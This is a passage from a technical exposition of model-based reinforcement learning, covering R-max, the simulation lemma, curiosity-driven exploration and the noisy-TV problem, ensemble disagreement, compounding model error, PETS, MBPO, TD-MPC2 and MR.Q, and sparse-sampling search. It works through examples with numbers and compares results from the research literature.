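In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) get a similar guarantee from a single plan. Their agent starts with a model in which every action in every state yields the maximum reward, R_max, and leads to a fictitious state that yields R_max forever. Once the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the model's entry for that state and action with the observed reward and next-state frequencies. It always follows the best plan in its current model and never explicitly decides whether to explore.

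This works because the model can only err by overestimating reward, assuming its known entries are exact (small errors in them add a little to the loss). The predicted reward of the best plan in the model is therefore at least as high as the actual reward of the best policy. If the agent follows the plan and rarely meets an unknown action, the prediction is nearly accurate, so the agent earns close to the best possible reward. If it earns much less, it must be meeting unknown actions, and it learns from them. The agent doesn't know in advance which will happen. Brafman and Tennenholtz needed this property because their proof also covers two-player games, where an opponent can keep the agent away from unknown situations. The agent then stays among entries it models correctly and earns the predicted reward.

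Optimism makes the agent try every untried button in the corridor before it settles down to collect the reward, although most of them only send it back. With a discount of 0.99 and an R_max of 1, an untried button has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in the model, or 83 from 19 presses away. Walking the corridor repeatedly has a value of only 4.5 from the start.

R-max must be given the value of the largest possible reward in advance. If that value is set too low, the agent may rate untried actions below a mediocre known one and get stuck, as an agent without any bonus can. Brafman and Tennenholtz write that they believe this requirement can be removed.

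A polynomial-time guarantee can still allow an enormous number of steps. The proof for R-max requires about (4NT·R_max/ε)³ tries before an action counts as known, where N is the number of states, T is roughly the number of steps the best policy needs for its average reward to get close to its long-run value, and ε is the acceptable error in that average. In the 20-state corridor, the best policy earns 0.05 per step. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the formula gives 800,000³, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ presses of each button. At a million presses a second, one button would take 16,000 years. An agent that knows the corridor is deterministic needs only one press to learn what a button does in a given state.

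### How much a small model error can matter

The number of tries is so large because the proofs require very accurate probabilities. The result that links the accuracy of a model to the accuracy of its values is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced for E3. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give for rewards between 0 and 1, it compares the value V of a policy in the real environment with its value V̂ in the model:

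|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ e/(1 − γ) + γd/(1 − γ)²

Here e is the largest error in the expected reward, and d is the largest *total variation distance* between the real and modeled distributions of the next state. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so d = 0.01 means the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability.

With a discount of 0.99, no value can exceed 100. If the rewards are exact and d is 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99, so a 1% error in the transitions can apparently make a model almost worthless.

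Lobel and Parr proved that the true worst case is only about half as bad. The usual proof adds a new 1% error at every step, so after 200 steps it has counted 200% of the probability as misplaced, which is impossible. They instead track how much the real and the predicted distributions overlap. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so after 100 steps they still share at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of their probability. The resulting bound is

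|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e)/(1 − γ(1 − d))

which is 100 − 50.3 = 49.7 for the same numbers. No smaller bound is possible, because a simple example reaches it. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that pays 1 per step, which is worth 100. In the model, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing, and the value drops to 50.3.

An error this large can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the agent could instead choose an option that gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever, which the model correctly values at 60. The planner would choose it and lose 40 in value. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from planning with a wrong model is at most twice the bound on the value error. Without the other option, the agent has nothing to decide, so the error of 49.7 does no harm, because a wrong value matters only if it changes which action looks best.

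Most 1% errors also do much less damage than the worst one. Suppose the forward buttons in the real corridor fail 1% of the time and send the agent back to the start, but in the model they never fail. The true value of the start is then 4.1 instead of the model's 4.5. The agent only loses some time when a button fails, and pressing forward is still the best policy.

Errors in states the policy never visits don't matter either. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. This is a weaker requirement for a fixed policy. But a planner searches for a policy with a high predicted value, so it may choose one that visits states where the model overestimates value, even if the model's average error on past data is low.

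A guarantee has to cover the worst case, so keeping the value error to at most 1 out of 100 in every environment requires d to be about 0.01%. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better guarantees require training models differently, because a sharper analysis can't provide them.

### When no state occurs twice

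E3 and R-max both count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. These counts are useless when each state is a camera image, because a robot that returns to the same spot will almost never record exactly the same image. Even a grayscale image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ different values. Every count therefore stays at zero or one, and the algorithms can't distinguish places the robot has explored from new ones.

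One answer is to use *pseudo-counts*, which rely on a generative model to estimate how common an observation is among past ones, so that similar images share their counts. According to *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), they can be sensitive to how the agent represents its observations and may not work well when these have many dimensions. A passing cloud can change far more pixels in an image than an opening door.

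An agent can also explore without counting anything. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent should reward itself for its model's prediction errors. Places where the model predicts badly are often places the agent hasn't learned about, and the reward disappears as the model improves.

The weakness of this idea is the *noisy-television problem*. A screen that shows random static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it, so the reward never disappears. Prediction error does not separate *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment.

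*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tests this in a grid of 30 by 30 cells, where each cell shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell's pattern is fixed in the left half of the grid and random on every visit in the right half. The agent starts at the border and takes 35,000 steps. The score is the model's final error on the left half, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent rewards itself for | Final error on learnable cells |
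|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar pixel patterns (random network distillation) | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Drop in prediction error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar positions (random network distillation) | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true amount of noise | 1.74 |

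(Random network distillation, or RND, trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is poor for unfamiliar inputs, and the agent uses its error as a bonus.)

A model that predicted an even chance of black or white for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent that pursued prediction error learned essentially nothing about the left half, which it had stopped visiting within a few thousand steps. Even exploring by visit counts did worse than moving at random, because it rewards a visit to a random cell as much as a visit to a learnable one. Random movement does unusually well in this test because the grid has no obstacles and the learnable half begins next to the starting cell, but it would be hopeless in the 20-state corridor.

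The best method in the table subtracts the error that would remain after learning. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to predict that error for each cell, which is easier than predicting the pattern itself. After 400 steps, the network's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value. The experiment left out methods that need several models, so it doesn't show how this approach compares with the main alternative.

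### Disagreement between models

An alternative is *ensemble disagreement*, in which the agent trains several networks on the same experience, each starting from different random weights, and rewards itself for going where their predictions differ.

A pixel of television static might be white half the time. After many observations, five networks might predict a probability of white of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Their average squared error is still about 0.25, but the variance between their predictions is only 0.00004. For a pixel in a room the agent has never entered, they might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with a variance of 0.08. An agent that explores where its networks disagree would therefore go to the new room, whereas one that explores where prediction error is high would stay in front of the television.

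The agent can also compute disagreement without knowing what really happens next. It can therefore plan towards unfamiliar situations before it has seen them, much as E3 plans a route to its extra state. Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues published in 2020, is based on this idea. As *Learning to See through Action* (2026) summarizes it, the method trains an exploration policy inside a learned world model and uses an ensemble of one-step predictors to estimate disagreement about the next latent state. The agent repeats the following cycle:

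1. It trains the world model on everything it has experienced so far.
2. It trains the ensemble to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action.
3. It imagines rollouts in the world model and gives each imagined step a reward equal to the variance of the ensemble's predictions.
4. It trains the exploration policy to maximize this reward, follows the policy in the real environment, and adds the new experience to its data.

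The agent needs no task during this phase. When someone later supplies a reward function, the agent can use the finished world model to train a policy for it. The ensemble adds relatively little computation because its members are small networks that share one world model.

*InDRiVE* (2025) applies ensemble disagreement to driving, averaging the variance over all the numbers in the latent state. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) instead measures disagreement about predicted rewards, so that the agent explores where its reward predictions are uncertain and ignores differences that don't affect its task. This helps only once the agent has some rewards to learn from. In the corridor, an ensemble trained only on zero rewards might predict zero everywhere. Agents that train on imagined experience also often use disagreement to avoid places where the model is unreliable.

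### Disagreement in noisy environments

Disagreement reduces the noisy-television problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested disagreement on a simulated car in a valley. They gave the agent an extra control that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and velocities into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited, averaged over five runs.

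| Exploration reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error in a learned feature space | 91% | 13% |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |

The feature space in the second row is supposed to filter out static by keeping only what the agent can affect. It fails here because the agent itself switches the static on. Disagreement does much better but still loses a third of its coverage. Hou and colleagues explain that an agent needs a lot of data to tell noise from dynamics it hasn't learned yet. Until all the networks have learned to predict the average of the static, their predictions for it differ too, and the agent spends its early steps at the static.

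*Learning progress*, the paper's own method, rewards the agent when its predictions improve. A second network estimates what the model's error was before the latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. Static never becomes more predictable, so the agent gets no reward on average for watching it. Noise reduced this method's performance the least, but without noise it visited fewer cells than the disagreement method. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, it reached about 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when an idle action triggered random images, more than any other method in the comparison.

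An agent drawn to noise may lose time but still complete its task. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a noisy television in one room of a grid world. An agent with an RND bonus spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent that simply pursued a goal. The RND agent's success rate fell by 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

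### Which rewards build useful models

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of exploration rewards. It tests 24 of them in the same agent, DreamerV3, which trains its policies on rollouts from a learned world model. As in Plan2Explore, each agent first explored without a task. The researchers then trained a new policy for a task inside the resulting model and measured how well it performed before any practice on that task in the actual environment.

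On 25 simulated control tasks, where the agent reads its own joint positions, many of the rewards led to policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task itself. Each agent had explored for a million steps. The results were much worse in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent sees images and must gather materials and make tools to obtain better materials. After five million steps of exploration, the best policy reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Many rewards that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks did not help there.

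Across nine settings, disagreement had a mean gain of 19.8%, slightly more than plain prediction error at 17.7%. This small difference is consistent with the grid experiment, because none of these environments has a noisy television. The advantage of disagreement depends on how much of the environment is unpredictable, and in these tests that may have been too little to matter. Two more elaborate ensemble methods had mean gains of 18.0% and 10.7%, and RND had 20.1%. Never Give Up, which multiplies an RND bonus by a bonus for states unlike those seen recently, had 23.8%.

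Keller and colleagues also let the agents practice with the real reward for 500,000 steps of Craftax, keeping the world model and its data but discarding the old policy. The agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from nothing. The second agent needed 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, about six times as many. But the first agent had already spent five million steps exploring, so it used more experience in total for a single task. Exploring first is worthwhile only if the agent can reuse the model for several tasks or if steps without a reward are easy to collect.

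More training inside the model did not always help. Before practice began, the researchers gave the new policies 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates on imagined experience alone. In a simulated walking task with camera images, more updates improved the policy both before and after practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the initial score but lowered the score after practice. With 500,000 updates, the initial score no longer improved and the result after practice was much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model predicts familiar situations well but not the transitions that lead to further progress, so a policy trained on it for longer fits more closely to what the model covers and learns less from the real game.

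## Continuous states and growing prediction errors in simulated running robots

The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and its task is to run forward as fast as possible. At every step the agent reads 17 numbers, which describe the positions and velocities of the robot's body and joints, and sets six more, one for each motor. The agent doesn't need a belief, because the 17 numbers contain everything it needs to know about the current state. But it doesn't know the dynamics, and it can't learn them state by state as an agent in the corridor can, because the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state.

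### The cost of a grid

A planner could still use a table if it divided each number's range into bins and treated all states in the same cell as one. Ten bins for each of the 17 numbers give 10¹⁷ cells, and storing one value per cell would take about 800 petabytes. Ten settings for each motor give a million actions. Even if every action has a single outcome, one sweep of value iteration would take 10²³ updates, or about 3,000 years at a trillion updates a second.

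Ten bins are also too few. A joint that has a range of 2 radians and turns at 1 radian per second takes 20 steps of 0.01 seconds to cross one bin. In most steps, the robot stays in the same cell, so the table doesn't record the movement. Using 20 bins instead of ten multiplies the number of cells by 2¹⁷, or about 131,000.

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general. They considered problems with n state numbers and m action numbers, where rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly from one state or action to the next. An algorithm may ask for the probability of any next state after any state and action, and it must compute the optimal value of every state to within ε. In the worst case, the number of questions it needs is at least proportional to

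(1 / ((1 − γ)² ε))^(2n + m)

where γ is the discount. The exponent contains 2n because each question names both a state and a next state. For the half-cheetah's dimensions it is 2 × 17 + 6 = 40, so halving the allowed error multiplies the bound by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

The proof uses an adversary. If an algorithm makes too few queries, it leaves much of the space unexamined, and the adversary can change the probabilities there enough to alter the optimal values. The algorithm gets the same answers either way, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. A well-chosen grid needs at most a constant factor more queries than the lower bound, so in the worst case it is about as good as any other method.

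Practical methods can still do better on easier problems. The bound applies to algorithms that compute values across the whole space, but a running robot visits only a small part of it. The bound also assumes random transitions with a smooth probability density, so it doesn't strictly cover a deterministic simulator. Chow and Tsitsiklis originally wrote that the same bound holds for finding a near-optimal policy. In *Errata* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 2007), they conceded that their short argument was insufficient but still thought the claim was most likely true.

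### Neural networks in place of a table

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaced the table with neural networks. For the half-cheetah, each network has on the order of 100,000 weights. It takes the 17 state numbers and six action numbers and predicts how the state will change over the next step. Its output usually varies gradually with its input, so training on a recorded transition also improves the predictions for similar states, and the robot doesn't have to visit any state twice.

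Training fits the network only to the recorded transitions. To show what happens elsewhere, Chua's group trained networks on 2,000 noisy points from two separate stretches of a sine curve. The networks agreed near the points but tended to disagree further away. Each network also estimated how noisy its target was. For unfamiliar inputs this estimate could take any value, sometimes falling to zero, which made a guess look certain, and sometimes growing towards infinity. The group fixed this by keeping the estimate within the range it had taken on the training data.

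A planner makes such errors more harmful because it searches for high scores. Suppose 2,500 plans are equally good, but the model's errors shift their scores at random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring plan will then be overrated by about 3.5 on average. Choosing actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them is called *model exploitation*, and it becomes more likely as the planner tries more plans.

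### How one-step errors grow

In a rollout, an error in one step affects the input to the next. The resulting growth is called *compounding error*.

Suppose the model's prediction for a single step is never off by more than e. Suppose also that the real dynamics are such that two states a distance d apart lead to states at most L × d apart if the agent takes the same action in both. L is the *sensitivity* of the dynamics, or their Lipschitz constant. Let E_k be the error after k steps. At the next step, the real dynamics could stretch the existing gap to L × E_k, and the model adds an error of up to e, so

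E_(k+1) ≤ L × E_k + e

The rollout starts from the true state, so E_0 = 0. Applying the inequality k times gives

E_k ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = e(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

(If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply k × e.) With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound has the following values:

| Sensitivity L | Error after 5 steps | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
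| 1.2 | 0.07 | 1.87 |

When L is above 1, a more accurate model extends the useful rollout only slightly. With L = 1.2, a model with a tenth of the one-step error would reach 1.87 after about 32 steps instead of 20.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same bound for random dynamics. They measure the distance between two distributions by how far probability would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other (the *Wasserstein distance*). The total variation distance in the simulation lemma is less suitable for continuous states. If the real system always moves to one state and the model always predicts a state a millimeter away, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the predicted state were a kilometer away. Asadi and colleagues also showed that L can be the smaller of the real system's sensitivity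 and the model's. For deterministic linear systems, the actual error can be as large as the bound.

Most systems do better. Friction and damping can bring nearby states closer together, making L less than 1. The error then never exceeds e/(1 − L), or 0.05 in the first row of the table. One-step errors can also cancel out. If L is 1 and the errors are independent and point in random directions, the typical error after 20 steps is about 0.045 instead of 0.20. A joint's limited range of motion also limits the error in its angle, whereas the bound for L above 1 grows without limit. L also describes the most sensitive state and direction, which a robot may rarely encounter.

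In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) varied the system, the data and the training method, using both simulated and real-world data. They found that the system's underlying dynamics had the strongest influence on the size and shape of the error.

Real errors can also exceed the calculated bound if e was measured on data similar to the training data. The derivation assumes that the one-step error is at most e in every state the rollout reaches. Once a rollout drifts away from the data, the one-step error may be much larger than 0.01.

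### Planning over an ensemble with PETS

Chua and colleagues combined five networks with model predictive control in an algorithm called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). They train each network on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. Every network predicts a mean and a variance for each number in the state. The variance represents noise, and disagreement between the networks represents a lack of data, as in Plan2Explore.

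To score a sequence of actions, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called *particles*, and simulates each one separately. At every step, it draws the particle's next state from the distribution that one of the networks predicts. The score is the total reward averaged over the particles, so an action sequence that looks good only because of one network's error loses much of its advantage.

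PETS searches for a good sequence with the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM:

1. Start with a normal distribution for each motor at each future step.
2. Draw 500 action sequences from these distributions.
3. Score each sequence in the model.
4. Keep the best-scoring sequences, and change the mean and variance of each distribution to match them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five rounds.
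6. Carry out the first action of the chosen sequence and replan.

*Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses PETS on the half-cheetah with a horizon of 30 steps, so each plan consists of 180 numbers. To choose the motor settings for one hundredth of a second, PETS scores 2,500 sequences with 20 particles each, which takes 1.5 million network predictions. Chua and colleagues note that a physical robot usually needs each decision in less than 50 milliseconds.

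They also tested the search separately by using MuJoCo itself to score the action sequences. This *true-simulator test* shows which failures remain when the model makes no errors. CEM earned far more reward than a planner that chose the best of 2,500 random sequences, so a planner with a perfect model can still perform poorly if its search is weak.

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) calculated the chance that random search succeeds in a corridor where, at each step, one of ten actions leads forward and the others end any chance of a reward. With a perfect model and 1,000 random plans, a planner has a 63% chance of finding the correct three steps, but only a one in ten million chance of finding the correct ten.

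On the half-cheetah, PETS matched the final performance of two model-free methods, using 1/8 as much data as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It learned all four of the paper's tasks within 100,000 steps, which is about 17 minutes of running for the half-cheetah.

Chua's group then compared different kinds of models. The ensemble of probabilistic networks did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, the simplest of the four. A single network that predicted only one outcome did worst. The choice of model mattered more than how the planner moved the particles forward.

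The ensemble also made PETS less sensitive to a horizon that was too long. When the future is uncertain, the particles spread out, and after enough steps their average reward hardly depends on the planned actions, so late steps have little influence on the choice of plan. A single network without uncertainty predicts one precise future, however unreliable, and its performance on the half-cheetah dropped when the horizon was too long.

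Two details of the experiments favored PETS. The learning curves show the highest reward so far, averaged over ten runs, so they can't fall when the agent gets worse. The original code also gave PETS the reward function and used hand-designed input transformations, according to *MBRL-Lib* (2021), a software library that reimplements PETS. In the library's more standard setup, PETS consistently earned less reward on the half-cheetah than the method described next.

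### Short rollouts from real states in MBPO

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, use an ensemble of probabilistic networks to train a policy in advance instead of planning at every step. Their method, Model-Based Policy Optimization or MBPO, avoids long rollouts by starting them from states that the robot has really visited:

1. Act in the environment with the current policy and store each transition.
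2. Regularly retrain seven networks on all the stored transitions.
3. Pick stored states at random and, from each one, simulate k steps with the current policy. Do this 400 times for every real step.
4. Use SAC to improve the policy on the simulated transitions, with 20 to 40 updates per real step.

The robot's task lasts 1,000 steps, but no rollout has to be that long. Many short rollouts from different points along the run can cover the same span, and errors have fewer steps to build up in each one. Even a one-step rollout can provide new data, because the current policy may choose a different action from the one the robot took earlier in that state.

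Janner and colleagues tried to derive the best k. The starting states come from an older policy, so short rollouts train the new policy partly on situations it would no longer reach. Long rollouts reduce this problem but accumulate model error. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the two policies and ε_m the model's error on data from the old one, both as total variation distances. The new policy's real return can fall short of its estimated return by at most

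2 r_max/(1 − γ) × [ γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ) + (γ^k + 2) ε_π + k(ε_m + 2ε_π) ]

where r_max is the largest reward. Going from k to k + 1 steps reduces the first two terms in the brackets by γ^k × ε_π in total and increases the last by ε_m + 2ε_π. Since γ^k is at most 1, the increase is always larger, and the bound is best at k = 0. Taken literally, the agent shouldn't use its model at all.

The bound is this pessimistic because it assumes that the model's error grows by the full amount of any change in the policy. Janner and colleagues measured the actual increase. The error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but more slowly when the model was trained on more data. They therefore replaced ε_m + 2ε_π with ε_m′, the model's error under the new policy. An extra step is then worthwhile as long as γ^k × ε_π is greater than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.10, the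 best length is 11 steps if ε_m′ is 0.09 and 69 steps if it is 0.05. If ε_m′ is above 0.10, the best length is zero again. Janner and colleagues used the formula to justify short rollouts, but not to set k.

They instead chose k separately for each task. For the half-cheetah, k stayed at 1 throughout. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule raised k from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping it at 1 retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained a worse policy, and with 500 steps the errors prevented effective learning.

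On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO also updates its policy far more often per real step than SAC normally does. When Janner and colleagues updated SAC at a similar rate without a model, it learned only slightly faster, which suggests that most of MBPO's gain came from the simulated data. They also found little sign of model exploitation. On Hopper, the policy's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns, and across all tasks the model tended to underestimate the real returns.

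Researchers disagree about how useful very short rollouts are. *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (2022) cites a 2018 study by Holland and colleagues, who found that one-step rollouts offered little benefit over model-free learning in high-dimensional problems. They concluded that rollouts must be longer to produce unfamiliar experience. The best length thus seems to depend on the task and the learning algorithm, and the 2022 paper's method adjusts it during training. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) ends each rollout when the model's uncertainty gets too high, so rollouts from familiar states can run longer.

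### Why an inaccurate model favors a shorter horizon

MBPO's rollout length affects the data that the policy learns from. A planner that chooses actions directly has a similar trade-off in its planning horizon. Looking further ahead never hurts if the model is exact and the planner searches enough, but when the model is inaccurate, each additional step adds error to a plan's score as well as rewards that the planner would otherwise ignore.

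Suppose the one-step error is 0.01, L is 1.2, and the reward changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between states. The errors in the predicted rewards can then add up to 0.2 over five steps and 10.2 over 20. If one plan's true total reward over five steps is 1 higher than another's, a five-step planner will always score it higher, because the errors in the two scores can shift the comparison by at most 0.4. With the same true difference over 20 steps, a 20-step planner may choose the wrong plan.

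Asadi and colleagues credit Jiang and colleagues (2015) with the idea of shortening the horizon when the model is inaccurate, and compare it to regularization in supervised learning. Regularization restricts a model so that it fits less of the noise in its training data. A short horizon likewise gives the planner fewer distinct plans to choose from, and so fewer chances to pick one because of a model error. This restriction becomes less useful as the model improves, which is consistent with the gradual increase in rollout length that worked best on Hopper.

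A planner with a short horizon can still miss a distant reward, as in the 25-cell grid. Adding an estimate of the last state's value helps only if the estimate is accurate enough.

### When better predictions don't improve control

Training usually optimizes a model's average accuracy in predicting the next state, but planning requires the model to rank actions correctly. Lambert and colleagues named this difference *objective mismatch* in 2020.

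Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 4. A model that predicts 8 and 7 leads to the right choice despite a squared error of 9 for each action, while one that predicts 4.4 and 4.6 leads to the wrong choice with a squared error of only 0.36 for each. The same can happen with predicted states. If whether a robot falls depends on how its foot lands, a model that predicts the landing worse but the rest of the stride slightly better may have a lower average error and still produce worse plans.

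One response is to train the model on the quantities that the planner will use. TD-MPC2, which Hansen and colleagues published in 2024, turns each observation into a latent state and trains its parts together to predict the next latent state, the reward, and the value of each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that TD-MPC2 has no decoder, the part of many world models that reconstructs the observation. The latent state can therefore leave out details that don't help with any of these predictions.

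TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead. It scores an action sequence by summing the discounted predicted rewards and adding γ³ times the estimated value of the last latent state. The search is similar to CEM, except that a learned policy proposes some of the initial sequences. The three-step horizon limits compounding error, and the value estimate accounts for later rewards.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), TD-MPC2 outperformed SAC, its predecessor TD-MPC and the world-model agent DreamerV3 on 104 control tasks, using the same settings for every task. Some of the robots had action spaces with as many as 39 dimensions. A single agent trained on 80 tasks kept improving as its model grew from 1 million to 317 million parameters.

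### Does planning still help?

To test whether a more accurate model makes planning more useful, Chang and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q. Like TD-MPC2, MR.Q learns to predict rewards and next states, but only to help its network form a useful internal representation. It chooses actions directly from a learned policy. The researchers gave MR.Q the same three-step planner as TD-MPC2 and tested TD-MPC2 without planning.

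On the half-cheetah, planning raised TD-MPC2's score by about 6,500 points and lowered MR.Q's by about 8,400. Yet MR.Q's error in predicting the next latent state was a third of TD-MPC2's. Its estimates of a plan's total value were worse, with an average error of 208 compared with 60, but worse value estimates don't explain the whole pattern. On several other tasks, MR.Q estimated total values more accurately and planning still lowered its score.

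Chang and colleagues attribute the damage to overestimated values. Both agents learn the value of following their policy network, but when planning is on, the planner chooses the actions that produce the data. The agents must then estimate values for policy actions that are missing from the data, and these estimates tend to be too high. Planning makes this worse by favoring sequences that end in overvalued states. Training the values on the planner's choices would avoid the mismatch, but it would require a separate search for every training example.

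The proposed solution, MRS.Q, adds planning to MR.Q but trains ten value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. This makes it harder for the planner to exploit errors in the value estimates, because a state gets a high value only if all ten networks rate it highly. The table gives average scores after a million steps, over ten runs per task. The Gym tasks include the half-cheetah, Hopper and Ant, and a Gym score of 1 matches TD3, an older model-free method. DeepMind Control is another set of simulated tasks, and HumanoidBench uses a humanoid robot. SimbaV2 is a recent model-free method, and BMPC extends TD-MPC2 by training the policy to imitate the planner.

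| Method | Plans when acting | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| SimbaV2 | No | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| MR.Q with planning | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

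Methods that act without planning have caught up with TD-MPC2 on many standard tasks and are far ahead on Gym. Planning is still competitive, since MRS.Q, which also plans, has the highest score on three of the four benchmarks, and its advantage is largest for the humanoid with hands. When Chang and colleagues reduced the number of value networks from ten to two, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the tasks with hands. Much of its success therefore depends on avoiding overestimation.

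The distinction between model-based and model-free methods has also become less clear. MR.Q counts as model-free because it never simulates the future, but it learns from the prediction tasks used to train environment models. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), which extends BMPC, lists another method of this kind, DR.Q, among its model-free competitors.

Planning may contribute only a little after training. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which studies gradient-based search, reports that TD-MPC2 scored 595 with planning and 551 with its policy network alone on Acrobot, a task that requires swinging a two-link pendulum upright. The paper also reports that penalizing plans with uncertain outcomes sometimes helped BMPC but considerably reduced TD-MPC2's performance, especially on tasks with many state and action dimensions.

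These comparisons count steps in the environment, which matter most when the robot is real and experience is hard to collect. In a fast simulator, computing time may matter more. *RN-D* (2026) compares learning by elapsed time. On a simulated humanoid, TD3 quickly reached a high score, while TD-MPC2 made little progress in the same time. On a cube-stacking task, TD3 failed to learn, and TD-MPC2 improved only late in training.

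## A fixed search budget in MuZero's learned model

Even with an exact model, a planner can run out of time. Atari games allow up to 18 different actions, so there are up to 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 × 10¹², possible sequences of ten actions. A planner that scored a million sequences a second would need about 41 days to score them all before choosing one action. If each action lasts four frames, as is common, ten actions cover only two thirds of a second of play.

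MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, runs just 50 simulations in a model it has learned before choosing each Atari action. Its search combines several older ideas for avoiding most of the possible action sequences.

### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the computation for one decision doesn't have to depend on the number of states. Their planner, like POMCP, needs only a simulator, and it works as follows:

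1. From the current state, simulate each of the k actions C times.
2. Do the same from every resulting state, and continue to a depth of H steps.
3. Give the states at the bottom of this tree a value of zero.
4. Work back up. An action's value is its reward plus γ times the average value of its C sampled next states, and a state's value is that of its best action.
5. Take the best action at the top.

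The planner needs only the average value of the next states, and a random sample can estimate that average well even if it misses almost all possible states. So C doesn't grow with the number of states.

But the running time is proportional to (kC)^H, where k is the number of actions, C is the number of samples per action and H is the search depth, so it grows exponentially with depth. Suppose there are two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount of 0.9 and an allowed loss of 1 out of a possible 10. The theorem then requires a depth of 79 and about 5 × 10¹⁰ samples per action, or roughly 10⁸⁷² simulator calls for one decision. If every action has a single outcome, one sample per action is enough, but the search tree still has 2⁷⁹ (about 6 × 10²³) branches.

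Kearns and colleagues also proved that no planner with only such a simulator can avoid exponential growth. Their example is a tree of depth H with two actions at every node and a reward at one random leaf, where a planner has to examine a large share of the 2^H leaves to find the reward. Every action sequence in this tree leads to a new state, whereas a wrong button in the corridor returns the agent to a state it already knows.

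Kearns and colleagues note that a planner can use estimated state values at the bottom of the tree instead of zeros. With a discount of 0.9, if this reduces the error at the bottom by a factor of ten, the tree can be 22 steps shallower and the error will have the same effect at the top. With two actions and no randomness, that makes the tree about four million times smaller.

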